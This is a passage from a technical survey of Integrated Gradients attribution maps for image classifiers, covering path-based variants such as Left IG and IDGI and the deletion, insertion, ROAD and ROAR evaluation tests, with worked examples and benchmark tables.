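*Integrated Decision Gradients* later compared Left IG with Integrated Gradients on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet101, ResNet152 and ResNeXt. Left IG again did better, in all twelve comparisons. For instance, when pixels were deleted in order of attribution on ResNet101, the average score (lower is better) was 0.148 for Left IG and 0.181 for Integrated Gradients.

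The same paper proposes as an axiom that a point on the path where the score isn't changing should contribute nothing to the map. Left IG only approximates this, because it gives full weight to every point before α* and none to those after. Integrated Decision Gradients instead multiplies the gradient at each point by the rate of change of the score there. This lowered the deletion result further, to 0.108, and beat Left IG in all twelve comparisons.

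The extra factor can break completeness even when the score never decreases, contrary to the paper's claim. For a single white pixel with a black baseline and the score x/2, the gradient and the rate of change are both ½ along the whole path. The attribution is therefore ¼, but the score rises by ½.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* gives less weight to gradients near the baseline, on the grounds that noise accumulates early on the path. This claim is hard to reconcile with these measurements, because the early part of the path gave the better maps. Guided IG and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* change the path itself, and other methods average maps over noisy copies of the image.

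Explaining the probability instead of the logit doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Miglani and colleagues note that the softmax's factor y(1 − y) shrinks the gradients along the flat stretch to near zero only if the probability y is close to 1 there. For the fireboat photograph, y levels off at about 0.4, where the factor is still 0.24.

### Splitting each step: IDGI

In *IDGI* (Important Direction Gradient Integration), Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) look for the noise within each step of the calculation rather than in one part of the path. Let Δ be the change from one interpolated image to the next, g the gradient at the start of the step, and d the change in the score. For a short step, d is approximately g·Δ, the sum of g_i·Δ_i over all pixels.

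We can split Δ into a part that points along the gradient and a remainder n at right angles to it:

Δ = (d / g·g) · g + n, with g·n = 0.

Moving the image along the gradient, which Yang and colleagues call the important direction, produces the whole change in the score. Moving it along n, the noise direction, leaves the score unchanged to a first approximation. Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the amount g_i·Δ_i for this step, which the split turns into

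g_i·Δ_i = d · g_i² / (g·g) + g_i·n_i.

The terms g_i·n_i sum to zero over all pixels, but individually they can be large. IDGI drops them. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the interpolated images from Integrated Gradients or another path method.
2. At each one, compute the gradient g and the change d in the score up to the next image.
3. Add d · g_i² / (g·g) to the attribution of each pixel i.

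On a step where the score doesn't change, d is 0 and no pixel gets anything. The shares g_i² / (g·g) add up to 1, so each step distributes exactly d, and the whole map adds up to the difference in scores. This is true with any number of steps, even one, so a matching total can no longer be used to check that there were enough steps.

Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers, with 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photographs for each. They used 200 steps and a black baseline, and applied IDGI to Integrated Gradients and to two methods that follow other paths. IDGI improved every measure for every classifier and path. With Integrated Gradients, it raised the insertion score (higher is better) from 0.348 to 0.478 on InceptionV3. The smallest of the 11 gains was on ResNet101V2, from 0.377 to 0.459. The maps also matched human annotations of the object more closely, which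 is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiments on ten of the architectures with 128 steps and mostly confirmed the gains. IDGI raised the insertion score of Integrated Gradients on all ten, but on ResNet152V2 it slightly lowered two other measures, one of them from 0.352 to 0.345. On three networks it also lowered the insertion score of a method that follows a path of blurred images, by at most 0.007. Only comparisons within one study are meaningful, because the absolute scores differ greatly between the studies. On InceptionV3, Integrated Gradients scored 0.348 in the original study and 0.135 in the repetition.

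Singhi and Kumari also found IDGI more sensitive than Integrated Gradients to the number of steps. On DenseNet169, IDGI's insertion score rose from 0.268 with 32 steps to 0.359 with 64 and 0.388 with 128, while the score for Integrated Gradients stayed between 0.125 and 0.130. They attribute this to the approximation d ≈ g·Δ, which is accurate only for short steps.

IDGI's formula uses the square of each gradient and omits the displacement. This has three consequences beyond the change in noise, all of which can be seen in small linear models.

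Squaring the gradients, as IDGI does, makes maps sparser even when there is no noise to remove. For the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄, a black baseline and four white pixels, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 2, 3, 4). Each value equals the drop in the score when that pixel alone is turned black. IDGI gives about (0.33, 1.33, 3, 5.33), which raises the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42.

Squaring also removes the sign, so no pixel can get a negative attribution on a path where the score never falls. For two white pixels and the score x₁ − 0.5x₂, Integrated Gradients gives (1, −0.5) and IDGI gives (0.4, 0.1). Under IDGI, pixel 2 appears to support the class, even though painting it black would raise the score.

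IDGI doesn't multiply by the displacement, so a pixel at its baseline value is no longer forced to get zero. For the edge detector x₂ − x₁ with the input (0, 1), Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (0, 1), while IDGI gives (½, ½) and so includes the black side of the edge. This may be an improvement, but it is unrelated to noise. The benchmarks compare IDGI as a whole with Integrated Gradients, so we can't tell from them which of these changes produced the better scores.

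### A pair of pixels that cancels

Left IG, Integrated Decision Gradients and IDGI all rely on the idea that attributions which cancel while the score stays flat explain nothing. The following score puts that idea to the test:

F = 5(x₁ − x₂) · h,

where h rises steeply from 0 to 1 where x₁ + x₂ = 0.4. With a black baseline (0, 0) and two white pixels (1, 1), both pixels equal α along the path, so x₁ − x₂ is always 0 and the score stays at 0. The gradient is (0, 0) up to α = 0.2, where h switches on, and (5, −5) from there to the end. The attributions are therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4 for pixel 1 and −4 for pixel 2.

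The two attributions add up to 0, which equals the difference in scores. Completeness would also hold if they were +400 and −400, or 0 and 0, so we can't infer the individual values from the total.

Both pixels still affect the score. Painting pixel 1 black gives the image (0, 1) and lowers the score by 5, while painting pixel 2 black raises it by 5, so the attributions have the right signs and nearly the right sizes. Dimming pixel 1 by only 0.1 also lowers the score, by 0.5, so pixel 1's effect isn't just the result of an artificial edge created by painting it black.

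We can test the corrected methods on such a pair by adding a third white pixel that contributes min(50x₃, 10) to the score. This term rises from 0 to 10 by α = 0.2 and then stays flat, so the whole score rises and then saturates, as is typical. Integrated Gradients gives (4, −4, 10). Left IG with a 90% threshold stops at α = 0.18 and gives (0, 0, 9). IDGI gives (0, 0, 10), and Integrated Decision Gradients also leaves the first two pixels blank. The Gini index rises from 0.22 to 0.67, the maximum for three pixels. But painting pixel 1 black would still halve the score, from 10 to 5, so the sparser maps are less faithful under removal here than the Integrated Gradients map.

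*IG2* (2024) infers from a saturated stretch that the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions, so the path is not changing the important features. The directions do differ for this pair of pixels, since the gradient (5, −5) is at right angles to the path direction (1, 1). But the path is still changing important features, because it changes both pixels and the score depends on both.

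Keeping everything that cancels would be just as wrong. Replace the pair's score with

20(x₁ − x₂) · b,

where b is 1 while x₁ + x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the path is (20, −20) from α = 0.2 to 0.4 and zero elsewhere, so the attributions are again 4 and −4. This time, painting either pixel black leaves the score unchanged, because x₁ + x₂ is then 1 and b is 0. Slightly dimming a pixel also has no effect. The attributions come entirely from dim images that the path happened to cross.

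The two pairs have the same map, and the score stays at 0 along the whole path for both, so no rule based only on the score's progress can keep the first pair and discard the second. Their gradients differ near the input, where the first pair's are still large and the second pair's are zero. Left IG would discard that part of the path.

Pairs like the first are plausible in image classifiers, because an edge-detecting filter gives neighbouring pixels weights of opposite sign and does not respond to an evenly lit patch. It is unknown how much of the cancelling attribution in a real photograph comes from such pairs. Left IG and IDGI have better average scores, which suggests that discarding cancelling attribution usually improves the ranking of pixels, but an average over thousands of images is weak evidence about a particular blank area in one map.

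Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the score and the gradients along the path. If much of the map comes from the flat stretch, they advise comparing the full map with Left IG. Pixels that are strong in the full map but vanish in Left IG are worth checking by changing them in the image and rerunning the classifier.

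## Removing pixels from a fixed model

We can check a doubtful pixel in a map by changing that pixel in the image and rerunning the classifier. The deletion and insertion tests extend this check to the whole ranking of pixels. They keep the classifier's weights fixed, unlike tests that train a new classifier on the altered images. Much of the evidence for Left IG and IDGI came from deletion and insertion, so it matters what a good score means and whether these tests suit sparse maps.

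### Deletion and insertion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define deletion by the following steps:

1. Sort the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the first k pixels with those of a reference image, the fill, which may be black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Record the classifier's probability for the class.
4. Repeat with larger k until the fill covers the whole image.
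5. Average the recorded probabilities. This gives the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed.

Insertion starts from the fill and puts the photograph's pixels back in the same order. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Many papers call the fill a baseline, but it need not be the image where Integrated Gradients starts its path.

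In a four-pixel example, the score is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄, all pixels start white (1), and deleted pixels become black (0). Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ranks pixel 4 first and pixel 1 last. Deleting pixels in that order leaves scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.5. The reverse order leaves 9, 7, 4 and 0, which average 5, and a random order gives 3.75 on average. Inserting pixels in the same three orders gives averages of 7.5, 5 and 6.25. A deletion score of 3 would therefore be only slightly better than chance here, although it looks low beside the full score of 10.

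The deletion score also depends on how evaluators sort negative attributions. For three white pixels and the score x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₃, the attributions are (1, −0.5, 0.1). Sorting by signed value, as Schinagl and colleagues do, removes pixel 2 last and gives a deletion score of −0.3. Sorting by absolute value removes pixel 2 second and gives −0.1.

### Other curves and other fills

Some papers call deletion "most relevant first" removal, or MoRF. In "least relevant first" removal, or LeRF, the evaluator starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, and the score stays high for as long as possible if the map is good. With the same fill, removing the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels leaves the same image as inserting the top 10%, so the LeRF curve is the insertion curve read backwards.

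AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in the score instead of the score itself:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removal steps. A high value is good when the most relevant pixels go first. In the four-pixel example, the drops are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so AOPC is 6. Evaluators can stop after a small number of steps L, which restricts the measure to the top of the ranking.

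The accuracy information curve (AIC) and the softmax information curve (SIC) are versions of insertion that start from a blurred copy of the photograph. Their horizontal axis shows an estimate of how much information the partly restored image contains, usually based on its compressed file size, instead of the number of pixels restored. AIC plots the classifier's accuracy against this estimate, and SIC plots the class probability relative to its value on the full photograph. Scattered pixels are harder to compress than a compact patch of the same size, so following a speckled map increases the estimate more for each pixel restored.

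ROAD fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise, instead of a solid colour. A solid fill leaves the outline of the removed region visible, and the classifier may still recognise a bird from a black patch in the shape of one. Because some neighbours may be missing too, the evaluator solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels at once. In a row of four pixels with values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, the two gaps become 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added.

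### How Integrated Gradients scores on ImageNet

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* compares Integrated Gradients with other methods on two convolutional networks, using 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and replacing removed pixels with zeros. The table includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the photograph.

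| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradients | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of all the methods in the full comparison, so the two scores lead to opposite conclusions about the method.

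The picture is different on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and combines information across them. Schinagl and colleagues ran both tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three fills. These are the results for the predicted class:

| Fill | Integrated Gradients, insertion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Integrated Gradients, deletion | Grad-CAM, deletion |
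|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.506 | 0.456 | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Average colour | 0.543 | 0.488 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Blurred copy | 0.614 | 0.550 | 0.227 | 0.323 |

Here Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM on both measures with every fill. The win is modest, because Grad-CAM was built for convolutional layers and Integrated Gradients still ranked second to last, ahead of only Grad-CAM. The margin also depends on the choice of images. On the full validation set, insertion minus deletion, averaged over the three fills, was 0.369 for Integrated Gradients and 0.212 for Grad-CAM. On a set of 5,000 confidently classified images, with a blurred fill for insertion and a black one for deletion, it was 0.518 and 0.496.

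*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tested Integrated Gradients on the same type of transformer and on a second one, DeiT-III-B/16. One test replaced up to 90% of the pixels with the average colour, least relevant first. The other used ROAD to fill in all but the 10% most relevant pixels and recorded the class probability. Higher values are better in both tests, and all are percentages.

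| Method | ViT-B/16, least relevant first | DeiT-III, least relevant first | ViT-B/16, ROAD | DeiT-III, ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient × input | 41.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The 54.0 for Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16 is close to the 0.543 that Schinagl and colleagues measured for insertion with the same fill. The two measurements use nearly the same curve, read in opposite directions, so their agreement is a useful independent check.

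Such agreement is the exception, as the two studies of IDGI already suggested. On VGG16, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports an insertion score of 0.098 for Integrated Gradients, while one comparison in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports 0.606. The score can change with the images, the fill and how the maps are prepared, so a claim that a modified path improves it needs results for the original and modified paths from the same table.

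None of these tables has a row for a random order, so they don't show whether a method ranks pixels better than chance. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this comparison on pictures of semiconductor wafers. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.486, against 0.498 for random orders. On a DenseNet, it did worse than random, with 0.544 against 0.508. Attention rollout, a method for transformers, scored 0.221 against 0.480 for random, so the test can detect an informative ranking. The experiment did not use ImageNet, and the reported results do not cover Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the closest control is the Distill study's comparison with random maps, where the method had a slight advantage.

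### Speckled images

Integrated Gradients often ranks scattered pixels highest, and removing scattered pixels creates more artificial edges than removing a patch of the same area. On a bright background, a black square of 10 × 10 pixels has a border 40 pixel-sides long, while 100 black pixels isolated from one another have borders that add up to 400. The extra edges matter because convolutional networks respond strongly to edges.

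This could explain the odd result on VGG16 and ResNet50, where Integrated Gradients got a good (low) deletion score but a poor insertion score. If speckle confuses the network whatever it covers, the probability falls quickly under deletion and rises slowly under insertion. A scattered random order might produce the same scores. Until someone runs that control on the same networks, the low deletion score is weak evidence that the map found the right pixels.

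Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes part of this effect, since speckle lowers both. By that measure, Integrated Gradients came last on both convolutional networks, with differences of 0.059 and 0.089, against 0.134 and 0.132 for plain gradients. But the subtraction is only a rough correction, because the two scores are computed on different images.

ROAD avoids most of the artificial edges but favours scattered pixels in another way. An isolated pixel removed from a smooth patch of sky gets back almost its original value, so removing it tests very little. When the evaluator keeps only the top 10% of pixels and fills in the rest, the fill can use scattered pixels as samples to rebuild a coarse version of the whole photograph. In a 224 × 224 photograph, 10% is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71 × 71 thumbnail. A compact patch with the same number of pixels shows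 one part of the scene in full detail, but the fill leaves the rest blurred.

The results of Trędowicz and colleagues fit this explanation. With the average colour as fill, Integrated Gradients scored 54.0 on ViT-B/16, slightly below two methods with smoother maps, LeGrad (56.4) and Extremal Perturbations (55.7). With ROAD and 10% of the pixels, Integrated Gradients scored 51.0, while LeGrad scored 26.0 and Extremal Perturbations 23.7. Both tests used the same images and maps, but they differ in how many pixels they keep as well as in the fill. SmoothGrad and gradient × input also work pixel by pixel but did poorly under ROAD, so the scatter can't be the whole reason. Testing a random 10% of the pixels would show how much of the score comes from sampling the picture evenly.

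### Ties and near-ties

A deletion test needs a ranking of every pixel, but a sparse map ranks only the pixels at the top. If 5% of the pixels hold all the attribution, the other 95% are tied at zero. Sorting software still puts the tied pixels in some order, such as row by row from the top left, and that order determines the shape of most of the deletion curve.

Near-zero attributions have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The software can rank 0.000002 above 0.000001, but the numerical error in the integral may well be larger than that difference, even when the attributions sum to about the right total.

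How much the arbitrary order of the tied pixels matters depends on the test and the fill. If removing the top 5% of pixels already brings the probability close to zero, the rest of the deletion curve adds little to the score in any order. The order usually matters more for insertion, because the top 5% alone rarely restores the class, so the score also depends on when the tied pixels are added. On a handwritten digit with a black baseline, the tied pixels are mostly black background. Filling them with black doesn't change the image, so their order matters little with a black fill, but it can matter with a grey one.

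SEAMS, a method by Trędowicz and colleagues, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. A longer search makes its masks sparser. Going from 50 to 500 search steps improved the least-relevant-first score from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the ROAD score with 10% of the pixels from 79.6 to 73.1. They attribute the drop to sparser masks ranking fewer pixels while the test keeps a fixed 10%. If a mask ranks only 6% of the pixels, the other 4% that the test keeps are unranked.

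Evaluators of sparse maps could shuffle the tied pixels several times and report the spread of the scores, or stop the curve where the attributions become smaller than their numerical error. Either method would separate the map's effect on the score from the sorting software's effect.

### What a ranking leaves out

Schinagl and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the attributions. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 16, 81, 256) have the same order and therefore the same scores, although their Gini indices are 0.25 and 0.59. Raising every positive attribution to a high power can make a map look as sparse as we like without changing its score on either test.

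A good deletion score is therefore limited evidence about sparsity. It may show that the bright pixels matter more than the dim ones, but not whether the dim pixels matter half as much or not at all. For the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄, pixel 1 looks negligible in the second map, but painting it black removes a tenth of the score.

Some tests do use the sizes of the attributions. One rescales the map to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the photograph by it and records the average percentage drop in the score. A smaller drop is better. In the comparison by Schinagl and colleagues on ViT-B/16, the drop was 22.9% for Integrated Gradients and 84.3% for Grad-CAM. However, if the rescaling sends the lowest attribution in a signed map to 0 and the highest to 1, pixels with zero attribution end up at ½ when the two extremes are equally strong. These pixels then stay visible at half brightness, which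 may be enough for the network to recognise the object.

Infidelity, the squared error between predicted and actual changes in the score, also depends on magnitudes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measured it on 184 images for a classifier that detects AI-generated pictures. Maps with the same value everywhere, which contain no information about the image, predicted the changes better than Integrated Gradients did, with an infidelity of about 1.1 to 1.2 compared with 3.31.

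That result is weak evidence against the map unless the attributions were first converted to the units the infidelity formula uses. The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the pixel, so it treats the attribution as a rate, in score per unit of pixel change. An Integrated Gradients attribution is already an amount of score. For example, if the score is 10x, x = 0.5 and the baseline is black, the attribution is 5, and painting the pixel black lowers the score by 5. The formula predicts a drop of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it reports an error for a correct attribution. Dividing each attribution by the pixel's displacement from the baseline fixes this.

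### Unnatural images and the choice of fill

Sundararajan and colleagues avoided pixel-removal tests in 2017 partly because the tests produce unnatural images. Using the same fill for every method cancels the artefacts only if the pixels are removed in similar patterns, which isn't the case when one map is scattered and another is blocky. ROAD handles the problem better by making the altered images more natural, but it removes less information when the removed pixels are scattered.

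In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods using 11 fills, including solid colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. They tested the methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images. The methods' ranking changed so much from one fill to another that an evaluator could favour a method by choosing the fill.

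A linear model shows part of the reason. If pixel i has value x_i and weight w_i, replacing it with a constant b lowers the score by w_i(x_i − b), which is the pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution with b as the baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the best possible deletion order on a linear model when the replacement value equals the baseline. Picard and colleagues prove this for b = 0, where gradient × input and two other methods are equally good.

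They also claim that plain gradients give the best order if the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The sign is wrong, because such noise brightens a pixel by ½ on average, so starting with the largest positive weights raises the score the most. The gradient does give the best order if the evaluator instead darkens each pixel by the same amount, since the score then falls in proportion to w_i. For example, take the score 3x₁ + x₂ and the image (0.2, 1). Painting pixel 1 black lowers the score by 0.6 and painting pixel 2 black lowers it by 1, so pixel 2 should go first. Darkening each pixel by 0.1 instead lowers the score by 0.3 for pixel 1 and 0.1 for pixel 2, so pixel 1 should go first.

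Insertion ranked the methods much more consistently on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of quality. They measured how far each altered image was from its nearest training image in the network's internal features. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so they think it gives the best score to whichever map brings the image close to the training distribution fastest.

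Most of the fills tested were not neutral. A ResNet50 given only the fill often predicted some class with high confidence. The fills that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data, so no standard fill both removed information well and kept the images close to that data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a fix, did not stabilise the ranking either.

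Picard and colleagues also object to filling the gaps with a generative model, although this would make the images look natural. For the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. When the evaluator removes that snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow, so the classifier's score stays high and the faithful map fails the test.

Their remedy is a separate fill for each network, an image that leaves the inputs to its last layer at zero. The network's scores then come only from the bias terms of that layer. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strength r of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases φ:

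φ* = argmin ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖².

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its penultimate layer. This fill balanced removing information against staying near the training data better than the standard fills did.

The remedy improves the altered images, but nobody has shown that it makes the ranking of methods more accurate, because the correct ranking for a ResNet50 is unknown. The fill is also neutral only when it covers the whole image, because a photograph with a few hundred scattered pixels from another image is still speckled.

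Picard and colleagues tested nine fills on a vision transformer and found deletion just as unreliable as on ResNet50. The results of Schinagl and colleagues for ViT-B/16 are less alarming. Under deletion, the methods ranked in the same order with black, average-colour and blurred fills, except that two methods with nearly equal scores swapped places. A large gap between methods that holds across these three common fills is better evidence than a single score, and it would be stronger if it also held with a noise fill.

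### The right output through the wrong features

Even if the removed pixels were replaced with a natural-looking fill, the model could still reach the right score through a different internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* calls a map output-faithful if its pixels control the score, and internally faithful if they control it through the features that supported the original prediction.

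The paper shows that a map can score highly on insertion and still be fragmented and noisy. Its method, EQO, optimises maps directly for insertion by adjusting a series of nested masks until the pixels they keep give the highest possible score. EQO's maps reached insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, far above every other method in the comparison.

The first test of these maps starts from an all-black image and runs the optimiser with each of the 999 other classes as the target. The optimiser reached the target class in 94.7% of the trials on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. The image contained no object to reveal, so the pattern of the mask itself must have produced the class.

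The second test looks at the network's channels, which are its internal feature detectors. On the original photograph, it switches off channels in a late layer one by one, always choosing the one whose loss hurts the class probability most, until that probability has fallen by half. It then repeats the insertion test with those channels off and computes

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / ordinary insertion score.

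A high ρ means that the score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction. EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Integrated Gradients had 0.357 and 0.335, in line with or below the other standard methods. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 barely changed the scores of any method, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the difference.

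For Integrated Gradients, the low ρ is only mildly reassuring, because its ordinary insertion score on VGG16 was just 0.098 and could not fall much further. The features of the partly restored images also stayed far from those of the full photograph, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 in the last block of layers, compared with 0.34 for EQO. Images built from its top-ranked pixels mostly failed to restore the original features, which is a different failure from reaching the right class through other features.

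EQO exploits the insertion score, but a map computed without that score is not optimized to do so. The finding therefore mainly concerns methods trained or tuned on these tests. The paper acknowledges that ROAD or other natural fills may also limit the exploit. Switching off channels can put a network into internal states that no photograph produces, so Sundararajan and colleagues' warning about altered images applies to this test too.

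## Removing pixels and retraining the model

In a deletion test, the score can fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. To separate these causes, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a new classifier on the altered images. They named the test ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain. The new classifier has seen filled-in pixels throughout its training, so if it is still less accurate than one trained on intact images, the altered images contain less information about the class.

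Removing pixels at random shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with the average colour. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the original drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model.

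Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

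### The protocol and its results

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

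Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it means the new classifier needed the pixels that the map ranked highest. Hooker and colleagues ran the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels and tested both removing and keeping the top pixels, which required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. They ran Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 25 steps.

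Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, do not use the network. The Sobel filter ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them. The table shows the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. The last three rows combine Integrated Gradients maps of 15 noisy copies of each image by taking their average (SmoothGrad), the average of their squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) or their variance (VarGrad).

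| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| VarGrad | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |

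Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on all three datasets, at every fraction of pixels removed. On Birdsnap, a new network lost only about six points of accuracy without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, but 28 points without a random 90%. Averaging the maps made the result slightly worse. Squaring them before averaging, or taking their variance, made it far better than random.

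Later studies on smaller images found much the same. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three retrainings per setting. After the top pixels of Integrated Gradients were removed, the main features of the objects were still visible and the retrained networks could still recognise the objects. The paper notes that the method performs poorly even though it satisfies axioms such as completeness and sensitivity. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until about 70% of the pixels were gone. These two studies share several authors, so they are not independent. But *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin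 and colleagues, 2025) again found Integrated Gradients worse than random at 90% removal on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs.

These results don't contradict the axioms, because none of them implies that the pixels with low attributions are useless to another network.

### Why a new network can replace scattered pixels

The accuracy of 63.53% from a random tenth of the pixels suggests that much of the information in a photograph is repeated across pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured correlations in CIFAR-10 of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. A linear prediction from one direct neighbour therefore accounts for about 79% of a missing pixel's variation (0.89² ≈ 0.79).

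The amount of information lost therefore depends on the pattern of the removed pixels. If we remove every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, half the image is gone, but every missing pixel away from the border still has four intact direct neighbours. If we remove the left half instead, most missing pixels have none. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) compared removing random single pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area, using CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks in per cent.

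| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Neither pattern depends on the network or the photograph's content, yet their results at 50% differ by 43 points. Integrated Gradients maps tend to be speckled, so the new network can use the remaining pixels in between to fill in much of what is missing. Khakzar and colleagues similarly explained that a grainy map of their own did worse than coarser maps because it left parts of each feature uncovered. A sparse map is at a disadvantage in this test if its few strong pixels are scattered, but much less so if they form one patch.

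Redundancy explains why accuracy stays high but not why it is higher than with random pixels, which are just as scattered.

### Why the maps did worse than random

The treatment of negative attributions is part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed value, so the pixels that counted most strongly against the class came last. Suppose 5% of a map's pixels have positive attributions, 85% zero and 10% negative. Removing the top 90% erases all the positive and zero pixels and leaves only the negative ones, which may lie on the object and strongly affect the network's output.

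Cai and colleagues show how such leftovers can help the new network. Suppose a large dark wheel appears in 80 of 100 pictures of trucks, 20 of 100 pictures of cars and no pictures of other classes. If the wheel counts towards "truck" and against "car", ROAR removes it from the trucks but leaves it in the cars. Before the removal, one in five pictures with the wheel showed a car. Afterwards they all do, so the new network can use the wheel to identify cars.

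The results from ImageNet fit this account. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, the new networks reached 70.38% accuracy, compared with 68.20% for the bottom 10% and about 63.5% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking were more informative than a random selection, as expected if large attributions of either sign mark useful pixels. Squaring each map, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, made Integrated Gradients slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the size of an attribution may indicate a pixel's importance far better than its sign does.

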